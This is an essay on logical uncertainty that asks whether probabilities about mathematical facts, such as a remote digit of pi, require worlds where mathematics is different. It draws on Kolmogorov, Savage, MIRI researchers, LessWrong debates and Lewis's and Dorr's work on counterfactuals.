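# Does probability about mathematics need worlds where mathematics is different?

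## Probability, possible worlds and the digits of pi

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who knows a formula for pi but hasn't carried the calculation very far is logically uncertain about the later digits. So is a programmer who can read a whole program but can't tell what it will print. Most people would give a probability of about one half that some remote digit of pi is odd. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worried about such probabilities since at least the middle of the twentieth century, because one of the two answers is mathematically impossible. Some hold that a probability of one half makes sense here only with a coherent account of a world in which the digit is different. Others reply that nobody can construct the alternative worlds for an ordinary coin toss either, or that probabilities don't need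 alternative worlds at all.

### A digit and a coin

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two reasons we might be unsure of a computer's output even if we know exactly what algorithm it runs. The input might have depended on a coin toss that we didn't see, or the computer might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which we haven't calculated. In both cases, one half seems to be the right credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1.

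A credence of one half that the digit is odd also expresses more than ignorance. Someone who gave 90% to "odd" for each of a thousand unexamined digits, and bet accordingly, would very probably lose a good deal of money. Odd and even digits turn up almost equally often in the part of pi that people have computed, though nobody has proved that they are equally frequent in the long run. So some credences about digits one has not worked out seem better than others, and a theory of probability ought to distinguish them.

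The usual theory goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published his axioms in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, it starts from a probability space, which has three parts:

- a set Ω of states, exactly one of which is the actual one;
- a collection of subsets of Ω, the events, which includes Ω itself and, along with any events, their complements and unions;
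- a measure P, which gives every event a number that is at least 0, gives Ω the number 1, and gives the union of two events with no state in common the sum of their numbers.

For one throw of a fair die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The event "even" is {2, 4, 6} and has probability 3/6, and "odd or less than 4" is {1, 2, 3, 5} and has probability 4/6. A random variable is a function that assigns a number to each state. (Strictly, the states that receive a given number must form an event, so that P applies to them.) For example, if a ticket pays $100 when a coin lands heads, the random variable "winnings" is 100 in the heads state and 0 in the tails state.

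Kolmogorov's axioms don't specify what a state is. In the die example, a state is a face. But a face leaves out everything else that is true when the die lands, such as the room it is in and the date. Philosophers therefore often treat states as possible worlds, where a world is a complete specification of which sentences are true. A proposition is then the set of worlds in which it is true, much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with a set of possibilities. One's credence in a proposition is the total weight on that set. For example, a credence of one half in heads means that half the weight is on worlds where the coin landed heads and half is on worlds where it landed tails.

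### Why the theory leaves no room for doubt about pi

The same method can be applied to pi, which begins 3.141592. Let X be the random variable "the sixth decimal of pi". X is 2 in every possible world, whether the coin landed heads or tails, because it is a necessary truth that the sixth decimal is 2. The event "X = 2" is therefore the whole of Ω, and its probability is 1.

The argument does not depend on our knowing the sixth decimal, so it also applies to digits we don't know. Let D be the 87,653rd digit. Whatever its value, D is the same in every world, so the event "D is odd" is either all of Ω or the empty set, and its probability is either 1 or 0. No way of weighting the worlds can make that probability one half, because D is odd in all of them or in none.

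We can write down a space with just two states, "odd" and "even", and give each a probability of one half. This space satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, but it is unclear what the labels stand for. With the die, the label 4 stands for a large class of possible worlds. If D is in fact odd, and "even" likewise stands for a class of possible worlds, then that class is empty. The dispute is roughly about whether the label can stand for something else, or needs to stand for anything.

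There is another route to the same result, and on the face of it this one does without worlds. We can attach probabilities directly to sentences, in which case the axioms require that every logical truth gets 1 and that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences add up to the probability of "one or the other". Suppose A implies B. Then B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A". These two alternatives exclude each other, so

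P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1+1=2 implies it, and a perfectly rational believer must be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1+1=2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

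The implication argument depends on what "implies" means. If the unseen coin landed heads, then "if 1+1=2, the coin landed heads" is true in the logician's thin sense of "if", which only excludes a true first half with a false second half. Nobody infers from this that we must be certain of heads. The inequality requires that A be impossible without B, and the coin doesn't meet that requirement because there are worlds where it landed tails, whereas there are no worlds where the digit is different. So the implication argument relies either on the same fact as the argument from constant digits or on proof. In the proof version, the axioms of arithmetic entail the true claim about the digit, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the claim. This version matters later because it shows that the problem remains for people who dislike talk of possible worlds, even though it seems merely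 to replace one requirement with another.

The demand is implausible because it is so strong. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, starts from a much milder case, in which someone recognises that an argument is valid and thinks, without being sure, that its premises are true. Plausibly, this should limit how far she can doubt the conclusion. But the standard axioms apply whether or not she recognises that an argument is valid, so one that nobody has yet found constrains her credences just as tightly as one she already knows.

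Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. Even ordinary applications of the theory rely on it. Testing a hypothesis by Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, points out that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. The encyclopedia article on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested whether the Sun bends starlight. Whether general relativity is true and whether the light bends are two yes-or-no questions, which would normally give four combinations. The article has only three, because relativity entails the bending, which rules out "relativity true, no bending". A physicist who has done the derivation is justified in excluding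 that combination. The standard theory also requires zero credence in it from a physicist who has read Einstein's equations but not yet worked out what they imply for light, even though she has no such justification.

### Savage's challenge

The statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory of "personal probability", in which the choices a person would make reveal her degrees of belief. His *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967) discusses problems with the theory, including one about the digits of pi. To obey the theory fully, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit must compute that digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize.

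Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a certain very remote digit of pi is odd, and the computer time needed to find out costs $20. The theory permits only two prices for the ticket, $10 and $0, and the buyer can learn which is correct only by spending the $20. A sensible person offers about $5 without finding out. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to paradox. A paradox might arise because working out whether a calculation is worth its cost is itself a calculation with a cost.

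A common defence of the probability axioms is that people who break them can lose money for certain. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Credences of one half in "odd" and one half in "even" for an unknown digit of pi avoid this loss, because the two tickets together cost $100 and return $100. But if the digit is even, a single $50 ticket on "odd" loses $50 in every possible world, which looks like a Dutch book made of one bet. Whether it is one depends on what "for certain" covers. The buyer was irrational if it covers all possible worlds, but merely unlucky, like someone who bet on heads and saw tails, if it covers all the outcomes she was in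 no position to exclude.

The philosopher Ian Hacking saw that the difficulty is general and concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. A detective who has all the clues but has not yet put them together is in the same position as someone betting on a digit of pi. Hacking's own answer was to relax the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B, so that it applies only once someone has proved the implication.

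Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate the challenge as a question about learning. They ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing". In the standard theory, a person learns by ruling out states. Computing a digit of pi rules out none, because the digit is the same in every state. The theory therefore cannot represent learning by thinking or computing, which is how mathematicians most often change their minds.

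### Not knowing the machine, and not knowing what it does

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein illustrate the difference between the coin and the digit in their technical report *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which took up the subject because it wanted a theory of reliable artificial reasoners, announced the report in *New report* (2015). In the example, a ball enters a box through a chute at the top, passes through a very complicated contraption, and comes out of one of two chutes at the bottom. One observer does not know which contraption is in the box. Another has the plans and understands every lever, but lacks the time or computing power to work out where the ball will come out.

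Uncertainty about which machine is in the box is empirical, or "environmental" in Soares and Fallenstein's terms. To remove it, someone has to open the box, or at least drop a ball in. Uncertainty about what a known machine will do is logical, and thinking alone can remove it. Most real situations involve both kinds. A poker player is empirically uncertain about her opponent's cards, and if she is slow to work out which hands those cards could make, she is logically uncertain about that too.

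Whether uncertainty is empirical or logical can depend on how much a person knows. Suppose someone knew the position of every muscle and every current of air at the moment of a coin toss, together with the laws of motion. Setting aside any real chance in physics, she would have enough information to deduce how the coin lands, so any remaining doubt about heads would be logical. An ordinary coin toss is a case of empirical uncertainty because nobody has that information.

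The box also shows that "possible" is ambiguous. It is natural to think that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Events with positive probability can happen, even if they don't." This "can" may refer to real possibility, meaning that the ball comes out on the left in some scenario consistent with logic and mathematics. It may also refer to epistemic possibility, meaning that the observer has not ruled out the ball coming out on the left. For the observer who doesn't know the machine, left and right are usually possible in both senses. For the observer with the plans, both are epistemically possible, but given the plans only one is really possible, and she doesn't know which. Soares and Fallenstein think it natural to extend probability theory to logically impossible worlds, such as one where a deterministic machine does something other than what it actually does. They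 recognize that this raises the hard questions of what exactly these impossible possibilities are and how one should distribute credence over them before any calculation.

### Three things people do with a probability

People use probabilities for several purposes. When the probabilities are about mathematics, the demand for worlds where mathematics is different may be reasonable for some of these purposes and not for others.

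The most modest way to assign a probability to a digit of pi is to hold a credence about it. Someone who gives 0.5 to "the digit is odd" needs a number that can guide her bets and fits with her other credences. For example, if she gives 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits, the five odd ones add up to 0.5. So far, it is not obvious that she has to describe any possible world.

She may also update a credence on a supposition. The probability of A given B is usually defined as P(A and B)/P(B). This sets the probability of possibilities that conflict with B to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. If she supposes that the digit is odd, her credence that it is a 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5, which is 0.2. This reasoning is easy to follow and seems right whatever the digit turns out to be. But if the digit is even, the official probability of "odd" is 0, and the ratio is undefined.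 Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because anything follows from a contradiction. The LessWrong entry turns this into an absurd argument about a bet on the digit: either "odd" or "even" is false, and the false one has a probability of one half; a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that I will win $1 billion; therefore the bet is worth at least $500 million.

Standard probability theory also has trouble with updating on mathematical truths. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But Zhang's theorem already has probability 1 in the standard theory, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

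Supposing that something is true also differs from making a counterfactual claim, which is about what would have been true. Ann bets on one side of a coin before the toss. You see her smile when it lands, and you know that she smiles only when she wins. If you suppose that the coin landed tails, you keep the smile fixed and conclude that she bet on tails. Then you learn that it landed heads, so she must have bet on heads. To work out what would have happened if it had landed tails, you keep that bet fixed and conclude that she would have lost and would not have smiled.

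When people imagine a coin landing the other way, they mostly agree to hold fixed more or less everything up to the toss. No toss comes before a digit of pi, so there is no earlier history to hold fixed. Suppose Ann bets that a certain digit is odd, and it is. If it had been even, she would presumably have lost her money. But it is unclear whether the computer that printed the digit would have been faulty, or would have been working properly and printed something else. It is also unclear whether the formula for pi would have been different, and whether the neighbouring digits would have stayed the same.

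## The case that alternative mathematical worlds are needed

Anyone who asks what else would differ if a digit of pi were different is asking for a description of a world. Some people think that a credence about the digit makes no sense until somebody can give that description. One way to put their argument is this:

1. A credence in a claim is the total weight that a person gives to the worlds where the claim is true.
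2. A credence strictly between 0 and 1 therefore needs worlds on both sides, some where the claim is true and some where it is false.
3. If mathematics settles the claim, whether or not anyone has worked out the answer, then one of the two sides contains no consistent world.
4. To update on a claim is to keep the worlds where it is true and discard the rest, so a person who updates has to know what else is true in the worlds she keeps.
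5. So a credence of one half in a settled mathematical claim is undefined until someone says what the missing worlds are.

The first three steps already cause trouble. In a thesis on reasoners who are not logically omniscient, the philosopher Bjerring notes that if only possible worlds count, a person has to be certain of every logical truth. Anyone who accepts this must either give up the credence of one half or allow some inconsistent worlds.

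Step 4 rules out defining the missing worlds as whatever the label "even" stands for, because the label doesn't specify what the next digit is in those worlds, or whether the twin prime conjecture holds there. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* thinks the whole problem is that we can't say what else is true in such worlds. When we condition on an empirical fact, the commenter writes, we imagine the consistent worlds where it holds and ask how often other facts hold among them. The commenter contrasts this with P=NP, the unresolved claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P=NP is false, any world where it is true is inconsistent. Everything follows in an inconsistent world, so it is meaningless to ask how often something else is true there.

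Even so, step 5 doesn't quite follow. Step 4 shows at most that updating is undefined. Step 5 also requires assuming that a number nobody can update isn't a credence, which is plausible but not obvious. The person who offers $5 for Savage's ticket on a remote digit of pi has a usable price today, even if she has no idea how learning the digit should change her other mathematical opinions.

### Where the rival views part company with the argument

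Some people reject step 1 and say that probability was never about worlds. *If probability is in the map, then what is the territory?*, another LessWrong post, replaces worlds with repeated trials of an experiment, so that "heads" is the outcome of a particular trial. *Against possible worlds*, by the blogger apeinthecoat102771, takes the same position. Hacking's relaxed rule for implication also conflicts with step 1, at least if all the worlds are consistent. The rule lets someone be surer of A than of B when A implies B but nobody has proved it, and no weighting of consistent worlds can reproduce that.

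I know of no view that targets step 2, which follows from step 1 and the probability axioms.

Some people dispute step 3 by looking for the missing worlds in mathematical logic, where some arithmetical claims that are true of the ordinary numbers are false in other structures that satisfy the same axioms. This helps only with claims that the axioms leave open, which don't include claims about a digit of pi. Others accept step 3 and add inconsistent worlds. In *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, Elliott (2019) describes this as a natural extension of what philosophers already do for all-or-nothing belief, but notes the difficulty that, under weak assumptions about the enlarged space, nobody can, in an important sense, express most of the propositions in it.

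The person who started the LessWrong discussion rejects step 4. On this view, a probability space describes someone's state of knowledge and Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating it, so worlds are not needed. They also object that the argument applies unequal standards, because nobody knows how to build the alternative worlds for a coin toss either. A strict defender of the standard theory can instead accept steps 1 to 3 and conclude that one half was always the wrong credence.

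### Impossible possibilities

Soares and Fallenstein come closer to the argument than any of these critics, but they present it as a research problem. They want to add impossible possibilities to probability theory, and they ask what exactly these are and what would be a reasonable prior over them, meaning the credences that a reasoner starts with.

A short program could search for a proof of some famous conjecture by checking every candidate with fewer than a googol symbols (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), then print either "proof found" or "no proof found". Anyone who reads the program can imagine both printouts, but one of them is logically impossible, and nobody can tell which without doing the search or finding a shortcut. So a person who takes both seriously is already treating something impossible as a possibility, and Soares and Fallenstein want to know what she is thinking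 about.

The question about priors is just as pressing, because a poor choice of impossible worlds gives absurd credences. Consider the ten sentences "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9". If a world can make each one true or false independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If we weight them equally, the chance that at least one of the five odd answers is true is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%, and the same goes for the five even answers. To get a credence of one half that the digit is odd, we have to exclude every combination except the ten in which exactly one sentence is true. That uses the mathematical fact that a digit has exactly one value. So even a credence of one half depends on allowing some mathematical falsehoods in the worlds and excluding others.

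In the abstract that MIRI published, Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory of reasoning with credences about mathematics exists yet, but they don't conclude that such credences are meaningless. They want a theory that covers, for example, an artificial reasoner considering a change to its own program. The reasoner can read the new program but may not be able to work out in advance what the program will do.

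The LessWrong entry on logical uncertainty bases its version of the argument on imagination. According to the entry, we can imagine a coin landing tails even if the air currents and muscle movements behind the toss guaranteed heads, but it is hard to imagine a world where mathematical facts are different.

This isn't very convincing as a claim about psychology. Anyone can picture a printout of pi with the wrong digit in it, and if nobody has calculated the digit, picturing "odd" feels no different from picturing "even". A stricter sense of "imagine" comes from a commenter called Richard, arguing about consciousness under *Hand vs Fingers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's post on reductionism. He counts a scenario as conceivable only if ideal reflection would reveal no logical error or hidden contradiction in it. The coin landing tails seems to meet this standard. We leave the air currents vague when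 we picture it, but someone could fill in slightly different ones without contradiction. A picture of pi with the wrong digit doesn't meet it, because filling in the calculation exposes the mistake. I think this is the best reading of the LessWrong claim, though it concerns what is possible in principle rather than what anyone can actually fill in.

### Naming the alternatives and constructing them

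The demand in step 5 to "say what the missing worlds are" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak one requires only naming the alternatives, such as "odd" and "even", while the strong one requires constructing them in enough detail that a person can reason inside them.

For betting, the weak demand seems to be enough. In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a robot has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime number, and it gets a cookie if it is right. Ten seconds is too short for the calculation, but the answer must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. The robot would get stuck if it tried to work out how good the world would be if the prime ended in 1 rather than 7, since at least one of those worlds is impossible. But because it cares about cookies and not about primes, it needs only a list of answers and a probability that each guess will win. Bets on coins are much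 the same, since few people who make them care about heads for its own sake.

The commenter who raised the problem of updating makes the strong demand. He or she concedes that there may be some fairly sane notion of a world with a different pi, but says that "we currently don't know how to build it" and that anyone who did know would have solved the problem of logical uncertainty. The test case is the probability that P=NP, given that the trillionth digit of pi is odd.

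That case is fairly easy for someone who sees no connection between the two claims. Suppose her credence is 0.04 in P=NP and 0.5 in "odd". She gives 0.02 to both being true, so her probability of P=NP given "odd" is 0.02/0.5, which is still 0.04. She can calculate this by assigning probabilities to the four combinations of true and false, without constructing a world.

Conditional probabilities are harder to assign when arithmetic connects the claims. Another commenter asks for the probability that 1 = 2, given that 7 = 11. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 0 = 4. If we may also divide by 4, we get 0 = 1, and adding 1 gives 1 = 2, so the probability is 1. But on a clock with only four hours, 7 and 11 are the same hour while 1 and 2 are different hours, so the probability is 0. Addition and multiplication still work on this clock, but division by 4 doesn't. The answer depends on which parts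 of arithmetic we keep, and supposing that 7 = 11 doesn't determine that. Similarly, someone who supposes that a digit of pi is odd wants to keep enough arithmetic to draw useful conclusions, but if she keeps all of it and the digit is in fact even, she gets a contradiction. The strong demand is for a principled way to decide how much arithmetic to keep.

### The billion-dollar bet

By the explosion argument in the LessWrong entry, a bet on the digit is worth at least $500 million, because the false parity has a probability of one half and implies anything, even a billion-dollar win. (The entry actually multiplies one half by $1,000,000, but the missing zeros don't matter.)

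To see what goes wrong, let E be "the digit is even" and W be "I win $1 billion", and suppose that the digit is in fact odd. The argument needs the conditional "if E, then W". In the thin sense of "if", this is true whenever E is false, so its probability is

P(if E, then W) = P(not E) + P(E and W).

A person who hasn't calculated the digit gives "not E" one half, and she gives "E and W" practically nothing, because she doesn't expect a billion dollars either way. Her credence in the conditional is therefore about one half. The axioms let her infer only that

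P(W) ≥ P(E) + P(if E, then W) − 1,

which comes to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If she then proves that the digit is odd, she can be certain of the conditional, but her credence in E drops to 0 and the sum is 0 + 1 − 1, which is 0 again. The argument gets its $500 million by combining the credence of someone who hasn't done the calculation with the conditional of someone who has.

The entry's wording makes this harder to see because it uses the letter Q for the parity that the digit doesn't have. Anyone can tell from that description that Q is false without calculating anything, so the credence in Q should be 0. Her credence of one half is in "even", which she doesn't know is false.

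The same step would fail for a bet on a coin. In *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, the questioner puts a tossed coin in an opaque box. Either "heads" or "tails" is false, but the false statement still has a probability of one half. If a false statement implies everything, this one also implies a billion-dollar win, and nobody should accept that conclusion about a coin.

Two people in the discussion try to find the mistake. One says that even if Q implies a win, we can't infer anything from that about the win when Q is false. This is deductively correct but doesn't solve the bettor's problem, because if she were certain of the implication and half confident in Q, she ought to be at least half confident of winning. The other person gives a better reply, which is that deriving anything absurd would require proving which of "heads" and "tails" obtains, and we can't. This person concedes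 that digits might be different because a proof exists. The questioner answers that an undiscovered proof doesn't help anyone derive a contradiction.

A defender of the explosion argument could use the strict sense of "implies". In that sense, an impossible "even" does imply W, and the standard axioms require P(E) ≤ P(W). But they also require P(E) to be 0, so the argument gives no reason to pay for the bet.

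However, someone who tries to meet the strong demand risks explosion. As the LessWrong editors observe, a finite amount of computing would make her certain of the digit. If she supposes that it is even and keeps calculating under that supposition, she will eventually derive that it is also odd, and then she can derive anything. Supposing that the coin in the box is tails carries no such risk, however long she thinks about it, unless she already has enough information to deduce how it landed.

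### Whether impossible cases can add up to 1

Even under the weak demand, the probabilities of the alternatives need to add up to 1 only if the alternatives exclude each other and cover every case. In the comments under *Hand vs Fingers*, a commenter whom others address as Michael doubts that we can have real probability distributions over "impossible possible worlds", because showing that a set of impossible cases adds up to 1 takes thought, which changes how thoroughly we have examined the cases and therefore changes their probabilities. He expects biases that nobody can correct, such as giving a conjunction more credence than one of its parts.

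Another commenter replies with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians have long said that it is almost certainly true, because the first trillion cases fit and because so much follows from it. The usual axioms of set theory, called ZFC, either prove it, disprove it, or do neither. Two of these cases are impossible, but since we don't know which two, it seems legitimate to divide our credence among all three. The commenter admits that this isn't strictly Bayesian, since an ideal Bayesian would already know all the consequences of the axioms.

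The example is good, but it supports Michael more than the commenter seems to notice. "Proved" and "disproved" exclude each other only if ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The third case, "neither", implies that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because if it were false, a finite calculation could show it and ZFC would disprove it. Suppose someone trusts ZFC, gives 85% to "proved", 5% to "disproved" and 10% to "neither", and splits the last 10% evenly between true and false. Her credence in the hypothesis is 90%. Once she sees that "neither" implies the hypothesis is true, her credence should rise to 95%, just from thinking harder about how her three cases relate to its truth.

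What Michael describes does happen, then, but it needn't prevent anyone from having a real distribution at each moment. The robot that guesses at primes shows how. It begins by giving every combination of true and false answers the same weight, and whenever it proves that a combination is impossible, it deletes that combination and shares the weight equally among the rest. With three possible answers A, B and C, there are eight combinations to start with, and the probabilities develop like this:

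| What the robot has proved so far | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| At least one answer is true | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 12/7 |
| Also, A and B are not both true | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 7/5 |
| Also, A and C are not both true | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Also, B and C are not both true | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last column starts above 1 because the robot doesn't yet know that the answers exclude each other. The weights on the combinations themselves add up to 1 in every row, and the robot can ensure this without number theory, using only the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". P(A) changes even in the last row, where the new theorem doesn't mention A. A commenter in the other LessWrong discussion sees this as a general difference between mathematical and empirical questions. We can usually choose when to look in a box, but when we think about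 mathematics we keep changing our minds about claims we weren't trying to settle.

Michael's worry about bias is harder to answer. Suppose a second robot treats B and C as a single answer, "not A". It starts by giving A a probability of one half and still does after proving that exactly one of its two answers is true, whereas the first robot ends up with one third. They have proved equivalent things about A and disagree only because they started with different lists. More proofs may bring them into agreement, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this before they have worked out the answer.

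## The reply that alternative physical worlds are no easier to construct

So far only mathematical claims have had to meet the demand for a constructed world. Nobody has had to describe in any detail the world where the coin in the opaque box landed the other way up. The person who started *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* thinks this is unfair, because nobody could describe that world either. LessWrong lists the question under the name Ape in the coat, with the date 16 September 2024. (To judge by the name, this is also the blogger apeinthecoat102771, who argues that probability was never about possible worlds.)

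### The argument in the thread

Ape in the coat begins by asking what would settle each question. Unlimited computing power would reveal the googolth digit of pi, and a device for seeing through boxes would reveal the coin, but neither would settle both questions. In each case, the person is uncertain because they happen to lack the means to find out. It is hard to see why lacking computing power should raise a philosophical problem that lacking an X-ray machine doesn't.

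When a commenter replies that the real trouble is updating, Ape in the coat asks whether there is no consistent world with exactly our physics and a different googolth digit of pi, and whether there is one with exactly our physics in which this particular coin landed differently. The commenter is firm that no world has a different pi, but more guarded about the coin. They say there is a consistent world where you have made all the same observations and the coin came up tails, but its physics may differ from that of the heads world. If so, looking at the coin would give you evidence about which physical theory is true.

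Ape in the coat answers that we don't know how to build worlds with different physics either. If using probabilities required us to build them, we couldn't use probabilities for coins. If a vague idea of how things might be otherwise is enough, we have one for pi as well, since the bettor may have misheard a question about some other digit or constant.

Another commenter objects that people construct worlds with different physics all the time, as in video games. A simpler example is a universe made of a single bit and one dimension of time, where the bit flips at regular intervals. But the commenter sees no way to reason oneself into believing that pi has a different digit in another universe, as long as pi is defined exactly enough, for instance by specifying what kind of surface the circle lies on.

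Ape in the coat grants that this is technically true but thinks it misses the point. A bet on a coin needs a pair of worlds that meet much tighter conditions:

- a person could live in either of them;
- she could reasonably be unsure which one she lives in;
- both fit everything she has observed about this toss;
- the coin lands heads in one and tails in the other.

A one-bit universe fails the first condition. Nobody knows how to construct a pair of worlds that meets all four, yet nobody counts this against probabilities for coin tosses. Requiring such a pair only for pi is, in Ape in the coat's words, "an isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that people apply to one case and forget in others like it. The appeal to exact definitions is just as selective. We could define a coin toss just as exactly, as this toss in this world, and refuse to discuss how it lands in any other. We don't,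 because that wouldn't capture what the bettor knows.

The first commenter made this reply easier than it had to be. A world where the coin landed tails could have the same physics as ours and a slightly harder flick of the thumb. Whether the thumb could have flicked harder depends on how much of our world has to stay the same.

### A different toss in a deterministic world

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the flick couldn't have been harder unless something else had been different too. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls laws deterministic when any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike for all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it. In our world, the coin landed heads. A world that obeys the same laws but where the coin landed tails differs from ours at the toss, so it also differs, at least microscopically,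 a minute before the toss and a billion years before that.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns this into a puzzle about a person who could have blinked once more than he did. Three assumptions about what would have happened if he had blinked look safe:

- the distant past would have been just as it was;
- the laws of nature would still have held;
- anything that follows from what would have been true would have been true as well.

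Under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that happened, including that he didn't blink. So if he had blinked, he wouldn't have blinked. And since anything follows from a contradiction, it is also true that if he had blinked, he would have turned into a butterfly.

This closely resembles the explosion argument about pi, and it supports Ape in the coat better than anything in the thread. If the coin landed heads, nobody can consistently suppose that it landed tails while keeping everything that determined the result, just as nobody can consistently suppose a different digit of pi while keeping all of arithmetic. But this support depends on determinism, which Dorr regards as a serious possibility but not an established fact. If a toss involves real chance, the same past and the same laws allow both results.

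Even under determinism, the two cases differ somewhat. Someone who supposes that the coin landed tails can give up either the exact past or the laws of nature, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what the world would be like either way.

### Small miracles

Lewis gives up the laws, though only slightly. His example is a world where Richard Nixon never presses the nuclear button, although the button works and nobody could have stopped the attack. What would have happened if he had pressed it? Lewis compares four kinds of world with the original:

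- In w₁, history matches the original perfectly until shortly before the fatal moment. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to the laws of the original world. He presses the button, and the missiles go off.
- In w₂, nothing breaks the original laws, so the past is different all the way back.
- In w₃, a second small violation stops the signal on its way to the missiles. There is no war, but there are fingerprints on the button, a slightly warm wire and a depleted gin bottle.
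- In w₄, a vast assortment of violations removes every trace, including the image of Nixon's finger in the light that has already left through the window.

Most people judge that there would have been a nuclear war. Lewis holds that a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its second half is true in the worlds most like ours where its first half is true, so he needs a standard of similarity on which w₁ comes closest. His standard gives most weight to avoiding big, widespread violations of law, which rules out w₄. A long stretch of perfect match with our world comes second, which puts w₁ ahead of w₂. Avoiding small violations comes third, and approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, so the second violation in w₃ doesn't bring it closer than w₁.

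For the coin, this gives a world exactly like ours until just before the toss, when a few extra nerve cells fire and the thumb flicks harder. Lewis calls the extra firing a miracle, but he means only that it violates the laws of our world. No world violates its own laws, because a law is at least a regularity without exceptions. The tails world therefore contains no contradiction, since it is only one of our regularities that fails there, and only once. The truths of arithmetic don't seem to be regularities of that sort, so a small miracle doesn't help us construct a world where a digit of pi is different.

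Lewis wanted his theory to show that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argues from the physics of irreversible processes that it fails to do this in many ordinary cases. Dorr objects to the miracles the theory relies on.

Suppose that L is a true deterministic law, and that a philosopher of physics called Frank has spent his career defending it, most recently in a public debate. If Lewis is right, any change in how the debate went would have needed a miracle, which would have made L false. So if someone had given Frank a glass of water during the debate, his life's work would have rested on a mistake. Dorr finds this bizarre. Frank can also be glad whenever he does something foolish, because his career would have been wasted if he hadn't done it.

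Dorr also uses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that is closer to betting. Alice is confident that a certain deterministic law holds. She has to affirm or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth. Suppose she also thinks the distant past would be the same whatever she said. Then if the law is true and she affirms it, denying it would have required a miracle that broke the law, so the denial would have been true. By that reasoning, a denial is at least as likely to be true as an affirmation, and more likely if the law might be false either way. So if the right decision theory is to do whatever would turn out best, Alice should deny a law she firmly believes.

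A defender of miracles could look for an equally embarrassing example on the other side. If a glass of water on a lectern would have meant a different past under the same laws, then it would have falsified some claim about the early universe, and somebody might have devoted a career to that claim. Dorr replies that nobody could, because the claim would have to specify a huge number of quantities, such as the distances between particles, to a preposterous number of decimal places. "Ordinary human beings cannot even formulate such propositions", he writes. At most, someone could defend the indirect claim that the early universe, whatever it was like, ruled out a glass on the lectern, and it isn't odd that a glass there would refute that.

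J. Dmitri Gallow uses causal models to try to keep both the laws and the past. As the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains, he accepts that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same, but he doesn't let us infer that both would have been true together. He therefore gives up agglomeration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* states as the rule that if A would have brought B and A would have brought C, then A would have brought both.

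The last of the blogger's eleven objections is about bets. Suppose you are sure that nothing has violated the laws and that you know the initial conditions. You should accept a deal that wins you $1 if the laws hold and loses you $1 if they don't, and a similar deal about the initial conditions. But on Gallow's theory it is unclear whether you should accept a single deal that adds up the two payoffs, because no model can represent the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together. The payoffs in the post don't quite add up, but the objection doesn't depend on them. The problem resembles the one about pi because each thing we want to keep is fine separately, but no consistent world includes them all.

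### Worlds that almost match ours

Dorr's own solution is to keep the laws and let the past differ very slightly. Lewis had considered such worlds (his w₂) and doubted that they could stay close to ours, because small differences have too many chances to grow into big ones. A world where Nixon lawfully presses the button might therefore have a wildly different past.

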